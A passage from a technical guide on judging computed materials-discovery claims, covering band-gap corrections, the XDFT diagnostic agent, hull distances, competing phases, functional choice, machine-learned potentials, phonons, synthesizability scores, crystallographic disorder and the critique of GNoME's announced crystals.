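| Zero-point vibration | −0.52 | 7.60 |
| Expansion due to that vibration | −0.12 | 7.48 |
| Exciton binding energy | −0.08 | 7.40 |
| Measured optical gap | | 7.69 |

Spin–orbit coupling is negligible for elements as light as magnesium and oxygen. Sharp exciton features usually appear only in a cold crystal, so the table includes no temperature correction. The corrected value of 7.48 eV is 0.29 eV below the measured fundamental gap of 7.77 eV, an error of about 4%. Miglio and colleagues find a smaller error because they compare 7.48 eV with a measured 7.67 eV, but that measurement is close to the exciton energy and is probably an optical gap.

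An older one-shot GW calculation for MgO gave 7.7 eV, close to the measured fundamental gap of about 7.77 eV, because two errors canceled. Starting from LDA made the gap too small, and holding the atoms fixed made it too large. Subtracting 0.64 eV for atomic vibration and lattice expansion leaves about 7.06 eV, which is 0.7 eV too low. Starting from HSE06 gives 8.53 eV, and the same correction brings it to 7.89 eV, only 0.12 eV too high. Published GW gaps for MgO range from 7.32 to 9.97 eV, so a researcher could choose one that matches the measurement.

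For zinc oxide, the vibrational correction moves Miglio and colleagues' calculated gap further from the measured fundamental gap of 3.44 eV, lowering it from 3.20 eV to 3.03 eV. They suspect that the kind of GW they used handles zinc's localized d electrons poorly. The same correction lowers the QSGŴ gap in the previous section from 3.61 eV to 3.44 eV, which matches experiment. The exact match may be partly luck, because the two corrected gaps differ by 0.41 eV even though both methods include electron–hole attraction. Across 12 materials, vibrational corrections raised the number of gaps within 4% of experiment from two to nine.

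### XDFT: diagnosing a metal that should have a gap

Sometimes the calculation predicts a metal and the experiment finds a semiconductor. *False metals, real insulators, and degenerate gapped metals* (2020) traces many such errors to calculations that are too constrained, for example by a small cell with no magnetic order or distortion. It warns against concluding from such an error that DFT cannot describe the compound.

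XDFT, an agent from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tries to find what the calculation left out. Li and Tang (2026) tested it in *A self-evolving agent for explainable diagnosis of DFT-experiment band-gap mismatch* on 90 compounds that PBE predicts to be metals but experiments show to be semiconductors. For 70 of them (78%), XDFT found a change to the calculation that opened a suitable gap.

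The agent chooses from a library of 41 hypotheses, such as a particular magnetic order, an added Hubbard U, a different crystal structure with the same composition, a missing atom or strain. It edits the structure or input file to match the hypothesis, runs the calculation in VASP and compares the new gap with the measured one. If the result doesn't match, the agent tries another hypothesis, for up to ten rounds.

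The agent learns across materials by updating the expected success rate of each hypothesis:

expected success = (5p + s) / (5 + s + u)

Here p is the initial guess, s is the number of successes so far, and u is the number of failures. A hypothesis that starts at 0.5, then succeeds three times and fails once, rises to 0.61. This rate makes up 60% of the score that decides what to test next. A language model's rating of the hypothesis for that material makes up 20%, and the hypothesis's suitability for the elements present makes up the other 20%.

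Li and Tang started with 124 candidate compounds from five sources. They excluded 18 because of errors in the source data, eight because of computing failures, and eight because PBE already agreed with experiment, which left 90. Of these, testing hypotheses in random order resolved 19%, a fixed order from a language model resolved 20%, and a simple order that a physicist might choose resolved 69%. A four-line rule based only on the elements present reached 71%, although Li and Tang derived it from the same results. Most of the success therefore came from trying common explanations first.

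| Elements | Resolved cases | What opened the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main group only | 12 | A different crystal structure (83%) |
| With d-block metals | 44 | Magnetic order with U (70%), magnetic order alone (16%), a different structure or a defect (5% each) |
| With f-block metals | 14 | Magnetic order alone (57%), magnetic order with U (36%), a defect (7%) |

Readers can use the table to check a new compound quickly. If an agent reports that a manganese or iron oxide is a metal, the result is not credible unless the calculation included magnetic order and U.

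A calculated gap counts as a match if it is between half and twice the measured value, so anything from 1 to 4 eV would match a measured gap of 2 eV. A verdict of "resolved" depends on the gap, so it doesn't show that the structure or magnetic order has the lowest energy, or that the laboratory sample had that structure or order. If the agent opens a gap by switching to another crystal structure, someone still has to check which structure the experimenters measured.

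A successful hypothesis may also be the wrong explanation, because the search stops at the first match and several changes can open the same gap. The library includes three values of U, and a large enough U opens a gap in many d-electron compounds. *Pseudopotentials, an overlooked source and remedy of DFT errors* (2025) reports that PBE wrongly predicted 14 of 54 copper-containing semiconductors to be metals. Replacing only the copper pseudopotential gave all 14 a gap, with no change to the magnetism, structure or U.

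Failures are also hard to interpret. XDFT flags unresolved materials as candidates for a new measurement, but Li and Tang attribute many of the 20 failures to effects missing from the library. In samarium selenide (SmSe), for instance, the samarium atoms fluctuate between two charge states.

### When the measurement is wrong: indium nitride

For many years, physicists accepted a band gap of about 1.9 eV for the semiconductor indium nitride (InN). New measurements then put it below 1 eV. According to *Band gap and band parameters of InN and GaN*, papers published over about 30 years report almost every value between 0.65 and 2.3 eV.

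At first, calculations could not determine the band gap of InN. LDA predicts that InN is a metal, and *Band structure parameters of the nitrides* lists calculated gaps from 0 to 1.8 eV, depending on the correction used. That paper corrected the LDA error semiempirically and got 0.8 ± 0.1 eV. GW calculations that started from exact exchange gave about 0.7 eV.

As crystals improved, most groups settled on the low value, and *Determination of InN-GaN heterostructure band offsets from internal photoemission measurements* (2007) describes a near consensus on about 0.7 eV. Earlier, *Mie-resonances, infrared emission and band gap of InN* argues that small clusters of metallic indium inside the samples absorbed and emitted the infrared light, and that the true gap is much wider than 0.7 eV. The suspicion was reasonable because an impurity phase can produce this kind of error.

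*Consistent set of band parameters for the group-III nitrides* (2008) attributes the wide range of measured values to the Burstein–Moss effect. Samples with many extra electrons absorbed light only at higher energies, so their gaps looked too large. Tuning U or the fraction of exact exchange to reproduce 1.9 eV would have built this error into the calculation.

Nagai and colleagues estimated how often recorded gaps are unreliable by drawing 50 compounds at random from a compilation of measured gaps and calculating the gaps of 49. For 15 of these, the recorded gap was smaller than the one from their uncorrected functional, although such functionals normally underestimate gaps. They conclude that these records probably come from another crystal structure or composition, absorption by defects, or a copying error. Benchmarks have milder problems too. The gaps in the 76-solid set of *Exchange-hole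 model for modified SCAN meta-GGA functional* were measured at different temperatures and follow different correction conventions.

Rejecting measurements because they disagree with calculations can become circular. In a larger benchmark, Nagai and colleagues flagged 36 solids whose measured gaps were far below hybrid and GW results. Removing them cut the average error of their own method from 0.43 to 0.36 eV. The flags may well be right, but each removal discards a case in which the calculations might have been wrong. A new measurement on a better sample, with its electron concentration reported, can settle such a case, as it did for InN.

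## Checking a claim that a compound is stable

A calculated band gap is useful only if the compound can exist. The main evidence that it can is its hull distance. This is a small difference between large energies, so modest errors in those energies can change whether the compound appears stable.

### How to compute a hull distance

The hull distance compares a compound with the best alternative arrangement of the same atoms:

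hull distance = formation energy of the compound − lowest formation energy that other phases can reach at that composition

Take two elements, A and B, which have formation energies of zero by definition. Chemists know one compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.50 eV per atom, and an agent proposes A3B at −0.27 eV per atom. The four atoms of A3B could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB:

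A3B → 2A + AB

energy of the mixture = (2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.50)) / 4 = −0.25 eV per atom

hull distance = −0.27 − (−0.25) = −0.02 eV, or −20 meV per atom

A3B therefore looks stable. Now suppose the search missed another compound, A2B, at −0.42 eV per atom:

A3B → A + A2B

energy of the mixture = (1 × 0 + 3 × (−0.42)) / 4 = −0.315 eV per atom

hull distance = −0.27 − (−0.315) = +0.045 eV, or +45 meV per atom

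A3B is now unstable, although nothing about it has changed. The principle is the same with more elements, and a program searches for the mixture with the lowest energy.

The hull here leaves out the compound under test, as in *High-throughput DFT calculations of formation energy, stability and oxygen vacancy formation energy*. Many databases list an "energy above hull" measured from a hull that includes the compound, so the value cannot go below zero. A compound listed at zero could be stable by 1 meV or by 200 meV.

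### Missing competing phases

Missing a phase in the search can make a candidate look more stable than it is, but never less, because adding a phase can lower the hull but never raise it. De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, measured this effect on about 180,000 crystals that an earlier project had generated by swapping elements in known structures. They found that 21.5% were stable against a hull built from the Materials Project, but only 12.5% were stable against the larger Alexandria database with the same DFT settings.

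An, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, rechecked 603 compounds that an earlier computational search had reported as stable. With a fuller set of competing phases, 298 (49%) remained stable. The vanadium bromide VBr5, for example, was on the hull when compared with the VBr2 and VBr3 listed in the Materials Project, but 29 meV per atom above it when the team added VBr4 and another form of VBr3. Both added phases came from the search that had proposed VBr5, so an agent should include its own other predictions among the competing phases.

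### Why some errors cancel

DFT formation energies are typically wrong by about 100 meV per atom, according to *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery* (2026). Part of that error comes from the pure elements, whose bonding differs greatly from that in a compound. This part often cancels in the hull distance, because both sides of the decomposition reaction contain the same atoms.

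Suppose that DFT puts the energy of pure A too high by 40 meV per atom. The formation energy of A3B is then 30 meV per atom too negative, and that of A2B about 27. If A3B decomposes into A and A2B, its hull distance is wrong by only 10 meV per atom, because only a quarter of the atoms end up as pure A. If a candidate decomposes entirely into other compounds, the error in A's energy doesn't affect its hull distance.

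Errors in the compounds' energies cancel only when the bonding on both sides of the reaction is similar. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) cites a comparison with experiment for 646 reactions in which a compound breaks down into products that include at least one other compound. The average error was 70 meV per atom for PBE and 59 for SCAN. A hull distance of −20 meV per atom is therefore weak evidence of stability by itself.

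Numerical differences are smaller, but they still limit how precisely DFT data can show whether a compound is stable. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) finds that two DFT databases disagree by 6 to 8 meV per atom.

### A second functional can change the verdict

GNoME, Google DeepMind's 2023 search, reported 381,000 new stable crystals based on PBE and PBE+U calculations. The GNoME team later released r2SCAN results for 139,541 of these materials, and Aduru found that 13% of them were not stable under r2SCAN. The rate depended strongly on chemistry. Among four-element compounds, it was 4% for alloys without rare-earth metals or first-row transition metals (scandium to zinc), and 31% for oxides with a first-row transition metal but no rare earth. Among all compounds, it was 43% for those containing iron and 25% for those containing manganese.

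These figures measure disagreement between two sets of calculations, so they don't show which is right, but in some cases experiments do. PBE puts nickel trichloride, NiCl3, on the hull, whereas SCAN puts it 109 meV per atom above, and experiments have found only NiCl2 to be stable. For barium iodide, BaI2, PBE gives a hypothetical structure an energy 9 meV per atom lower than that of the known one, and SCAN correctly reverses the order. An and colleagues used SCAN to recompute 166 candidates that had passed their other checks, and 109 remained stable.

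r2SCAN isn't always the better judge, though. Functionals of the SCAN family exaggerate magnetism in metals. For the iron carbide Fe3C, SCAN gives a magnetic moment of 6.87 Bohr magnetons per formula unit, compared with 5.75 from PBE and 5.3 from experiment. Aduru suggests that this could explain why iron compounds change status so often, but did not test it. For a metallic iron or cobalt compound, a disagreement between PBE and r2SCAN leaves the question open.

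Researchers also train models to convert PBE energies to the r2SCAN scale. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (2026) reports that such a model improved the ordering of phases overall but still misplaced some, notably MoCl4. A low average error therefore does not guarantee the right set of stable phases.

### Mixing PBE and PBE+U, and the energy of oxygen

The +U term adds a positive energy, so a PBE+U energy is not comparable with a PBE energy. The Materials Project applies U to eight metals (vanadium, chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, molybdenum and tungsten), but only in oxides and fluorides, so it calculates an iron oxide with U and metallic iron without it. To put both on one hull, the project adds a fixed adjustment for each metal atom calculated with U, typically more than 1 eV.

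The adjustment cancels if the candidate and all its decomposition products are oxides, because each side has the same number of adjusted atoms, but not if one product is a metal or a sulfide. Even among oxides, U shifts the energy of one charge state relative to another, and a fixed adjustment per atom can't correct that. An agent's hull distance is meaningless if the agent takes the competing phases from the database but uses a different value of U from the database's for the candidate, or leaves out the adjustment.

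Oxygen needs a correction as well. PBE binds the O2 molecule too strongly, which makes oxides look less stable than they are. The Materials Project corrects this by about 0.7 eV per oxygen atom in the oxide. In the reaction BaTiO3 → BaO + TiO2 the correction cancels, because no oxygen gas forms. In the following reaction it doesn't:

SrFeO3 → SrFeO2.5 + ¼ O2

Each five-atom formula unit of SrFeO3 loses half an oxygen atom when it decomposes, so omitting the correction of 0.7 eV per oxygen atom would make the compound look less stable by 0.5 × 0.7 eV / 5 = 70 meV per atom. A reader should therefore check whether the decomposition products include a gas.

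Corrections can also change whether a compound near the cutoff counts as stable. *Periodic Trends in Oxygen Vacancy Formation Energies Across Binary Main-Group Metal Oxides* (2026) compared its own r2SCAN hull for 39 oxide structures with two Materials Project hulls, one that mixes functionals and corrects the oxides and one that uses only r2SCAN. Two of the structures, one of aluminum oxide and one of tin oxide, passed the stability cutoff with some hulls and failed it with others.

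### Machine-learned potentials

Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) introduced Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that tests how well machine-learned potentials identify stable crystals. Each model relaxes a set of generated crystals and predicts their hull distances, which the benchmark compares with PBE and PBE+U results. The table gives some of the scores it listed on November 25, 2026. Precision is the share of a model's predicted stable crystals that are also stable in DFT. F1 combines precision with the share of stable crystals that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

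| Model | Added | F1 | Precision | Average error (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 0.935 | 93% | 17 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | 0.925 | 93% | 18 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | December 2024 | 0.852 | 85% | 28 |
| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 0.669 | 58% | 57 |
| CHGNet | March 2023 | 0.613 | 51% | 63 |

The best potentials have improved little since early 2025, but some agents still use older ones, so it matters which potential an agent used. On a different benchmark, *FACTO* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in formation energy of 22 to 41 meV per atom for nine recent potentials.

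The functional's error adds to these. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that the benchmark always takes the hull from DFT, so a model's systematic errors don't cancel. They also don't cancel when an agent computes its candidate with a potential and takes the competitors from a DFT database.

Precision is also much lower near the hull, where most announced compounds lie. *CrystalJev* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined crystals that potentials trained on Materials Project data placed within 5 meV per atom of the hull, and found that only 19% to 46% were stable in DFT, depending on the potential. One reason is that 1.6 times as many crystals lie in the 25 meV just above the hull as in the 25 meV just below, so errors make more unstable crystals look stable than the reverse.

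The benchmark may also overstate how well the newest models perform, because 99.4% of its distinct test structures have a counterpart in Alexandria, a source of their training data. Kang and colleagues therefore generated new candidates by swapping elements and ran DFT on a random sample. Of 1,984 candidates, 113 (5.7%) were stable. The potentials still ranked the candidates well, but forecasts calibrated on the benchmark overestimated the share that were stable by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. Potentials are therefore good for choosing which candidates to check with DFT, but a claim of stability should not rest on a potential's prediction.

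### Phonons and imaginary modes

Relaxation can stop in the wrong structure, because the forces on the atoms vanish at the top of an energy hill as well as at the bottom of a valley. To tell the two apart, a phonon program moves atoms by about a hundredth of an ångström in a supercell and records the forces that result. From these it calculates the stiffness of every pattern of vibration. For a small displacement Q along one pattern, the energy is:

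E(Q) = E(0) + ½ ω²Q²

If the energy falls as the atoms move along a vibrational mode, the square of the mode's frequency, ω², is negative and ω is imaginary. Programs usually plot such a mode with a negative frequency.

As the atoms move along an imaginary mode, the energy falls at first and then rises again. Including the quartic term gives E(Q) = E(0) − aQ² + bQ⁴, which has two minima at Q² = a/2b, each a²/4b below E(0). An imaginary mode therefore rules out the announced structure at low temperature but not necessarily the compound. The usual next step is to shift the atoms along the mode and relax the crystal again. The distorted structure has a lower energy, which reduces the hull distance, but the band gap needs recalculating because the earlier value was for the original structure.

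Three things complicate the result:

- Heat can stabilize the symmetric structure. If the valleys are shallow, the atoms move between them and occupy the symmetric positions on average. Cubic barium titanate has imaginary modes in calculations, yet it is the real structure above about 120 °C.
- Small imaginary frequencies can be numerical errors from loose settings or a supercell that is too small. A small supercell can also miss a real instability whose pattern doesn't fit inside it.
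- A potential with accurate energies may have poor phonons. eqV2 M has an average hull-distance error of only 20 meV per atom on Matbench Discovery, but it ranks 42nd because its error for thermal conductivity, which depends on the vibrations, is 1.77 on a scale where 2 is the worst.

Molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms at a chosen temperature, is a useful second test. An and colleagues ran it and the phonon test on their 298 candidates with a machine-learned potential. Of these, 187 passed the phonon test, 252 passed a one-nanosecond simulation, and 166 passed both. Another 86 had imaginary modes but kept their structure when heated, and 21 had no imaginary modes but changed when heated. The simulations kept the shape and size of the cell fixed, which can suppress some transformations, and a nanosecond is too short to show slow ones.

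### Temperature and oxygen pressure

A standard hull applies at absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic compounds above 1,000 K. At that temperature the phases with the lowest free energy are the stable ones, and the free energy falls as entropy rises:

free energy = energy − temperature × entropy

Entropy has a modest effect on the relative stability of solids, but it can decide a close case. At 1,273 K, an entropy difference of 0.1 Boltzmann constants per atom changes the relative free energy by 11 meV per atom. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) compares LaNb3O9 and LaGaO3, which lie 31 and 33 meV per atom above the hull at absolute zero. Heating brings LaNb3O9 closer to the hull and moves LaGaO3 further away. Site disorder would add more entropy.

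When a gas takes part, the effect is much larger. At 1,000 K and one atmosphere, the free energy of oxygen gas is about 1.1 eV per atom lower than at absolute zero. SrFeO3 releases half an oxygen atom per five-atom formula unit, so heating it to 1,000 K favors decomposition by 0.5 × 1.1 / 5 = 0.11 eV, or 110 meV per atom. Pressure changes the free energy of each oxygen atom by:

½ kT ln(p/p₀)

Here k is the Boltzmann constant, T the temperature, p the oxygen pressure and p₀ one atmosphere. Lowering the oxygen pressure a hundredfold at 1,000 K favors decomposition by a further 20 meV per atom, and raising it a hundredfold makes decomposition less favorable by the same amount. A hull distance at absolute zero is therefore a poor guide to the stability of an oxide whose metal is in an unusually high charge state, because such oxides tend to lose oxygen on heating. Oxides with metals in low charge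 states may instead take up oxygen in air.

### Why unstable compounds exist and stable ones may not form

Many known crystals are metastable, which means that they lie above the hull but survive because their atoms can't easily rearrange. The standard statistics come from *The Thermodynamic Scale of Inorganic Crystalline Metastability* (Sun, Dacek and colleagues, 2016), which analyzed 29,902 known phases. Schlesinger and colleagues summarize that about half of the crystals in the ICSD are on the hull and 90% of the others lie within 67 meV per atom of it, which leaves about 5% of all the crystals farther out.

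Counting compositions instead of structures gives a lower figure, because several known structures can share one composition and normally only one of them has the lowest energy. *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids* finds that about 34% of ICSD compositions are metastable at absolute zero.

Sun and colleagues propose that a metastable crystal is generally left over from conditions under which it was the most stable phase. Diamond, for example, forms under high pressure and persists after the pressure drops. If they are right, a low hull distance isn't enough to show that a compound can be made, because some structures may never be the most stable phase under any conditions a laboratory can reach.

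How far above the hull a material can be and still form depends on its chemistry. *Thermodynamic limit for synthesis of metastable inorganic materials* (2018) argues that a crystal is very unlikely to form if it has a higher energy than the amorphous solid of the same composition. This energy limit agreed with what is known about more than 700 structures in 41 systems. Some families of materials lie far outside the usual range. Chemists routinely make metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, in solution, yet only five of the 20,373 in the database of *Predicting the Thermodynamic Limits of Metal–Organic Framework Metastability* are on the hull.

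A compound on the hull may also fail to form. A solid-state reaction starts where grains of the ingredients touch, and whatever forms first there can use up the ingredients. Schlesinger and colleagues score a reaction's selectivity by combining the energy released in forming the target, the competition from other products, and the target's tendency to react further with leftover ingredients. Lower scores are better. For LaNb3O9, the competing compound LaNbO4 has a much stronger driving force to form, and the score is 102 meV per atom. LaGaO3, at nearly the same hull distance, scores 40. Of 2,495 published reactions, 92% scored 100 or less. Chemists have made both compounds, so a high score suggests difficulty but doesn't rule out synthesis.

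Schlesinger and colleagues then applied both tests to 2,673 oxides from a generative model. Only 40% were within 100 meV per atom of the hull, and 16% also had a recipe scoring below 100. They calculated the energies with CHGNet, which tends to make generated crystals look slightly too stable, so the true shares may be lower.

### Models that predict synthesizability

Some agents add a "synthesizability score" from a model trained on past syntheses. Journals rarely report failed syntheses, so most of these models use positive–unlabeled learning. Compounds with an experimental record are the positive examples, and hypothetical compounds from databases are unlabeled. Training treats the unlabeled compounds that least resemble the positives as probably impossible to make.

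Researchers mostly measure how many known compounds such a model recognizes. The four models that Schlesinger and colleagues tested each recognize 80% to 90%. That figure does not show how often the model wrongly approves a compound, and on the 2,673 generated oxides the four disagreed widely:

| Model | Source of unlabeled examples | Share of the oxides called synthesizable |
|---|---|---|
| PU-CGNF | Hypothetical compounds in two databases | 77% |
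| SynCoTrain | Hypothetical oxides in the Materials Project | 72% |
| PU-CGCNN | Hypothetical compounds in the Materials Project | 50% |
| SynthNN | Artificial chemical formulas | 14% |

Of the 679 oxides more than 200 meV per atom above the hull, PU-CGCNN, PU-CGNF and SynCoTrain classified 39%, 56% and 66% as synthesizable, respectively. Only SynthNN's rate fell to zero for the least stable compounds. The unlabeled formulas in its training data look less like real compounds than the other models' do, which may be why it classifies fewer compounds as synthesizable.

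The positive examples are also biased, because they record what chemists chose to make, and those choices follow trends. Park and Walsh (2026), in *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction*, report that more than half of the ICSD's entries for rare-earth copper oxides, a family that includes well-known superconductors, date from 1987 to 1996. Training a model on the dates as well raised the share of known compounds it recognized from 47% to 52% on one strict test. The model also gave higher average scores to unreported compounds that resemble recent discoveries (0.34) than to those that resemble old ones (0.20). This difference could reflect real synthesizability, since chemists have had longer to exhaust the older families, but it also means that part of the score reflects what is popular.

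Small chemical changes can also affect whether a method accepts a compound. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, used such models to select 92,310 of GNoME's 554,054 candidates. Their method accepted 11 of the 17 candidates they list as matching crystals chemists have made. It accepted Ho5Ru2O12 but rejected the compounds with dysprosium, thulium or lutetium in place of holmium, although all four exist with the same structure type.

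These scores are informative, since some compositions that Park and Walsh's model rated highly were already in the literature, though missing from its training data. But an agent that creates candidates by swapping elements in known structures will tend to get high scores, because its candidates resemble the positive training examples by design. A high score is a reason to try a compound sooner, but it should not replace any of the checks below.

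### A procedure for checking stability

A careful check can remove most of the compounds that a search has called stable. Of 603 such compounds from an earlier search, 109 (18%) passed all of An and colleagues' tests.

1. Rebuild the hull from several databases, at least the Materials Project, Alexandria and the Open Quantum Materials Database, and include all combinations of the candidate's elements. Use the databases as a source of structures and recompute the energies of the phases near the hull, because energies from different databases have different settings and corrections. Then write out the decomposition reaction. It shows which errors cancel and whether a gas forms.
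2. Search for competing phases that no database contains. Swap the candidate's elements into known structures with the same and neighboring compositions, relax them with a recent potential, and run DFT on the lowest. Try more than one magnetic order for each serious competitor, since a competitor in the wrong order has too high an energy and flatters the candidate. Relax the candidate from several slightly distorted starting points as well. When Kang and colleagues did this for 461 crystals, a few more turned out to be stable. Be more skeptical in systems with few known compounds, where someone may yet find a competitor.
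3. Recompute the candidate and all of its main competitors with a second functional, usually r2SCAN. The Materials Project's r2SCAN hull is not a shortcut, because it includes only the phases that someone has already recomputed. As a rough guide, a compound more than 70 meV per atom below the hull with both functionals is probably stable against the known competitors. One between −70 and +70 is undecided, and the report should give the range.
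4. Run phonons on the final structure, with the same magnetic order and U as in the energy calculation. A potential is good enough for a first pass, but DFT should confirm the result for any compound that someone plans to announce. Follow every clear imaginary mode to the lower-energy structure and repeat the hull and band gap calculations there.
5. Add temperature. Phonons give the vibrational entropy of the candidate and its competitors, and the free energy of oxygen gas is in standard tables. Plot the hull distance against temperature for the oxygen pressures that a furnace can provide. If the compound is stable only at low temperature, where atoms hardly move, or only at an oxygen pressure that ordinary furnaces can't reach, the announcement should state those conditions.

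## Checking whether the predicted order is real and the compound is new

A compound can pass every stability check and still not form as predicted, because those checks compare the simulated crystal with other compounds and not with a version of the same crystal whose atoms are shuffled. If two similar elements swap places at random in the furnace, the product is a different crystal from the predicted one, and chemists may already know it. A reader therefore has to check whether the predicted order is real before checking whether the compound is new.

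### Why a simulated crystal is always ordered

A DFT calculation puts one nucleus at each atomic position in the unit cell. The cell for Hf2MoIr contains two hafnium atoms, one molybdenum and one iridium. Every copy of the cell has the molybdenum and iridium in the same positions, so the simulated crystal is perfectly ordered. Simulating a random mixture requires a much larger cell and many trial arrangements. If two elements share eight positions, there are 70 ways to place four atoms of each. If they share 64 positions equally, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways, although many are equivalent by symmetry.

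The calculation also leaves out the entropy that favors the random mixture in a hot crystal. If a fraction x of the shared positions holds one element and the rest hold another, the entropy per shared position is:

S = −k [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

For equal amounts of the two elements this is k ln 2. At 1,273 K (1,000 °C), kT is 110 meV, so mixing lowers the free energy by:

kT ln 2 = 110 × 0.693 = 76 meV per mixing atom

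In Hf2MoIr, half of the atoms mix, and the entropy of mixing lowers the free energy by 38 meV per atom. The Open Quantum Materials Database and the Materials Project put this compound only 12 and 9 meV per atom below their hulls.

The hull distance is the wrong number to set against the entropy, though, because it measures competition from other compounds. The right one is the energy cost of disordering, which is the average energy of the random arrangements minus the energy of the ordered one. Databases don't list it. A compound can be far below the hull and still disorder if its atoms can swap places cheaply. Setting the cost equal to the entropy term gives a rough temperature above which the crystal disorders:

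T = cost per mixing atom / (k ln 2)

If disordering a compound takes 40 meV per mixing atom, the estimated disordering temperature is about 670 K. Firing the compound at 1,273 K therefore produces the disordered form, and slow cooling may not restore the order, because atoms in most inorganic solids hardly move at 670 K. If disordering takes 150 meV per mixing atom, the estimated temperature is about 2,500 K, so the order should survive firing at 1,273 K.

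The estimate is rough because some neighboring pairs of atoms remain more common than others in real mixtures, which reduces both the energy needed for disorder and the entropy gained. The entropy formula also assumes that two elements fill the shared positions completely. *Classification and statistical analysis of structural disorder in crystalline materials* (Antypov, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes seven types of disordered site and proposes changes to the entropy calculation, because partly filled positions that are close together affect one another.

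Di Gianluca and colleagues held Hf2MoIr at 1,000 °C for a week, and the predicted order was still absent. The order may be stable only at lower temperatures, where atoms move too slowly for it to form. It may also be unstable at every temperature, or a week may have been too short.

According to Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, calculating the effect of disorder takes too much computing time for large searches because it requires many arrangements in large cells. For a single compound, a simpler check is practical. Someone can build a cell with at least eight shared positions, relax 10 to 20 random arrangements with the settings used for the ordered crystal, and average the energies. If the average is less than about 76 meV per mixing atom above the ordered crystal, the compound will probably be disordered at 1,273 K. The band gap then needs recalculating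 for several of these arrangements, since the announced gap belongs to the ordered crystal. Disorder can remove the property that made a compound interesting. Jakob and colleagues cite LiMoN2, which a computational search proposed as a superconductor with a high transition temperature before the searchers found that disorder spoils its superconductivity.

### GNoME and its critics

The best-known dispute about artificial order concerns GNoME. In November 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals. The accompanying paper called this an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials known to humanity. Cheetham and Seshadri, who have spent decades making inorganic compounds, examined the first 250 of 2,047 entries in a public showcase, then picked ten at random from the 384,870 that GNoME listed as stable.

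They found a known relative in the ICSD for all ten. Only one had the same symmetry as its relative, and most of the others had lower symmetry because GNoME had given similar atoms separate positions. Finding a relative takes some knowledge of chemistry. Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11 looks new, but hafnium and zirconium are nearly interchangeable, and niobium would probably mix with them too. If all three are counted as one metal, M, the formula becomes M16Ir8N4, or M4Ir2N, which is the known compound Zr4Ir2N with some of its zirconium replaced.

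The ten entries are a small but random sample. If fewer than about 74% of the list had such relatives, there would be less than a 5% chance that all ten sampled entries had them. The result depends on what Cheetham and Seshadri accepted as a relative. A compound with a known structure type can still be new, since entirely new structure types are rare even among compounds that chemists make.

Their comparison of symmetries covers GNoME's whole list. Crystallographers sort crystals into space groups by the symmetry operations that leave them unchanged. The two most common groups in the ICSD, Pnma and P2₁/c, each account for about 8% of its structures, but only 1.6% and 0.7% of GNoME's list, respectively. The four most common groups in GNoME's list contain 35% of its entries, and all four lack a center of inversion. Only one of the 24 most common groups in the ICSD lacks a center of inversion,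 and that group contains 1% of the ICSD's structures.

Artificial order explains the difference well, because putting two nearly identical atoms on separate positions removes symmetry. In TbSmSeO2, for example, GNoME put terbium and samarium on separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and similar radii (0.92 and 0.96 ångströms). If the two were mixed, the crystal would have the known, more symmetric structure of La2SeO2. Cooling also lowers the symmetry of some real crystals, and the calculations describe absolute zero, but Cheetham and Seshadri saw no sign of this effect in the entries they examined.

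They also found problems that have nothing to do with order:

- 18,138 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are available only in tiny amounts, and a further 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list.
- Some formulas break the usual rules of valence. The predicted TbSmF30 contains whole fluorine molecules, possibly because of errors in the energy of fluorine gas.
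- Some entries have an obvious known analogue. K3Nd(AsO4)2 has almost the same structure as K3Nd(PO4)2, and arsenates often copy phosphates.

Cheetham and Seshadri propose that a predicted compound should be credible (someone could make it), novel (more than a trivial extension of known compounds) and useful (there is some evidence of a function). They found little evidence of compounds in GNoME's list that met all three criteria. GNoME's main examples of useful compounds were lithium conductors, but many of these contain elements such as tellurium and iodine, and such conductors usually break down at the voltages in a battery. Cheetham and Seshadri still judged the compositions credible overall, and they expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds that they hadn't found.

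In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind stood by all the claims in the GNoME paper. It said that it had deliberately used known structures with different elements, and that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted compounds. By 2025, a spokesperson put the number at more than 700, according to Nature. Those compounds show that the method can find real ones. But 700 is about 0.2% of the stable list, and the figure isn't a success rate because it leaves out failed attempts. Cubuk, who had by then left DeepMind, accepted that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered, and described GNoME as a signpost to compounds worth investigating. The evidence supports this claim, which is much weaker than the one in the announcement.

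### Predicting disorder from the formula

Jakob and colleagues trained a model to estimate from a chemical formula alone whether a compound's elements will share positions in the crystal. Of the 219,719 ICSD structures they collected, 47% had some form of disorder. Disorder becomes more frequent as the number of elements grows, and it mostly involves similar elements, especially pairs of rare earths. Metals almost never share a position with elements such as oxygen or chlorine.

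For training, they kept 118,684 structures measured at room temperature and pressure, and removed those in which an element only partly fills a position. Elements shared positions in 35% of the remaining structures. On structures held back for testing, the model was right 90% of the time, compared with 65% for calling everything ordered and 75% for a rule based on the most mixing-prone pair of elements in the formula.

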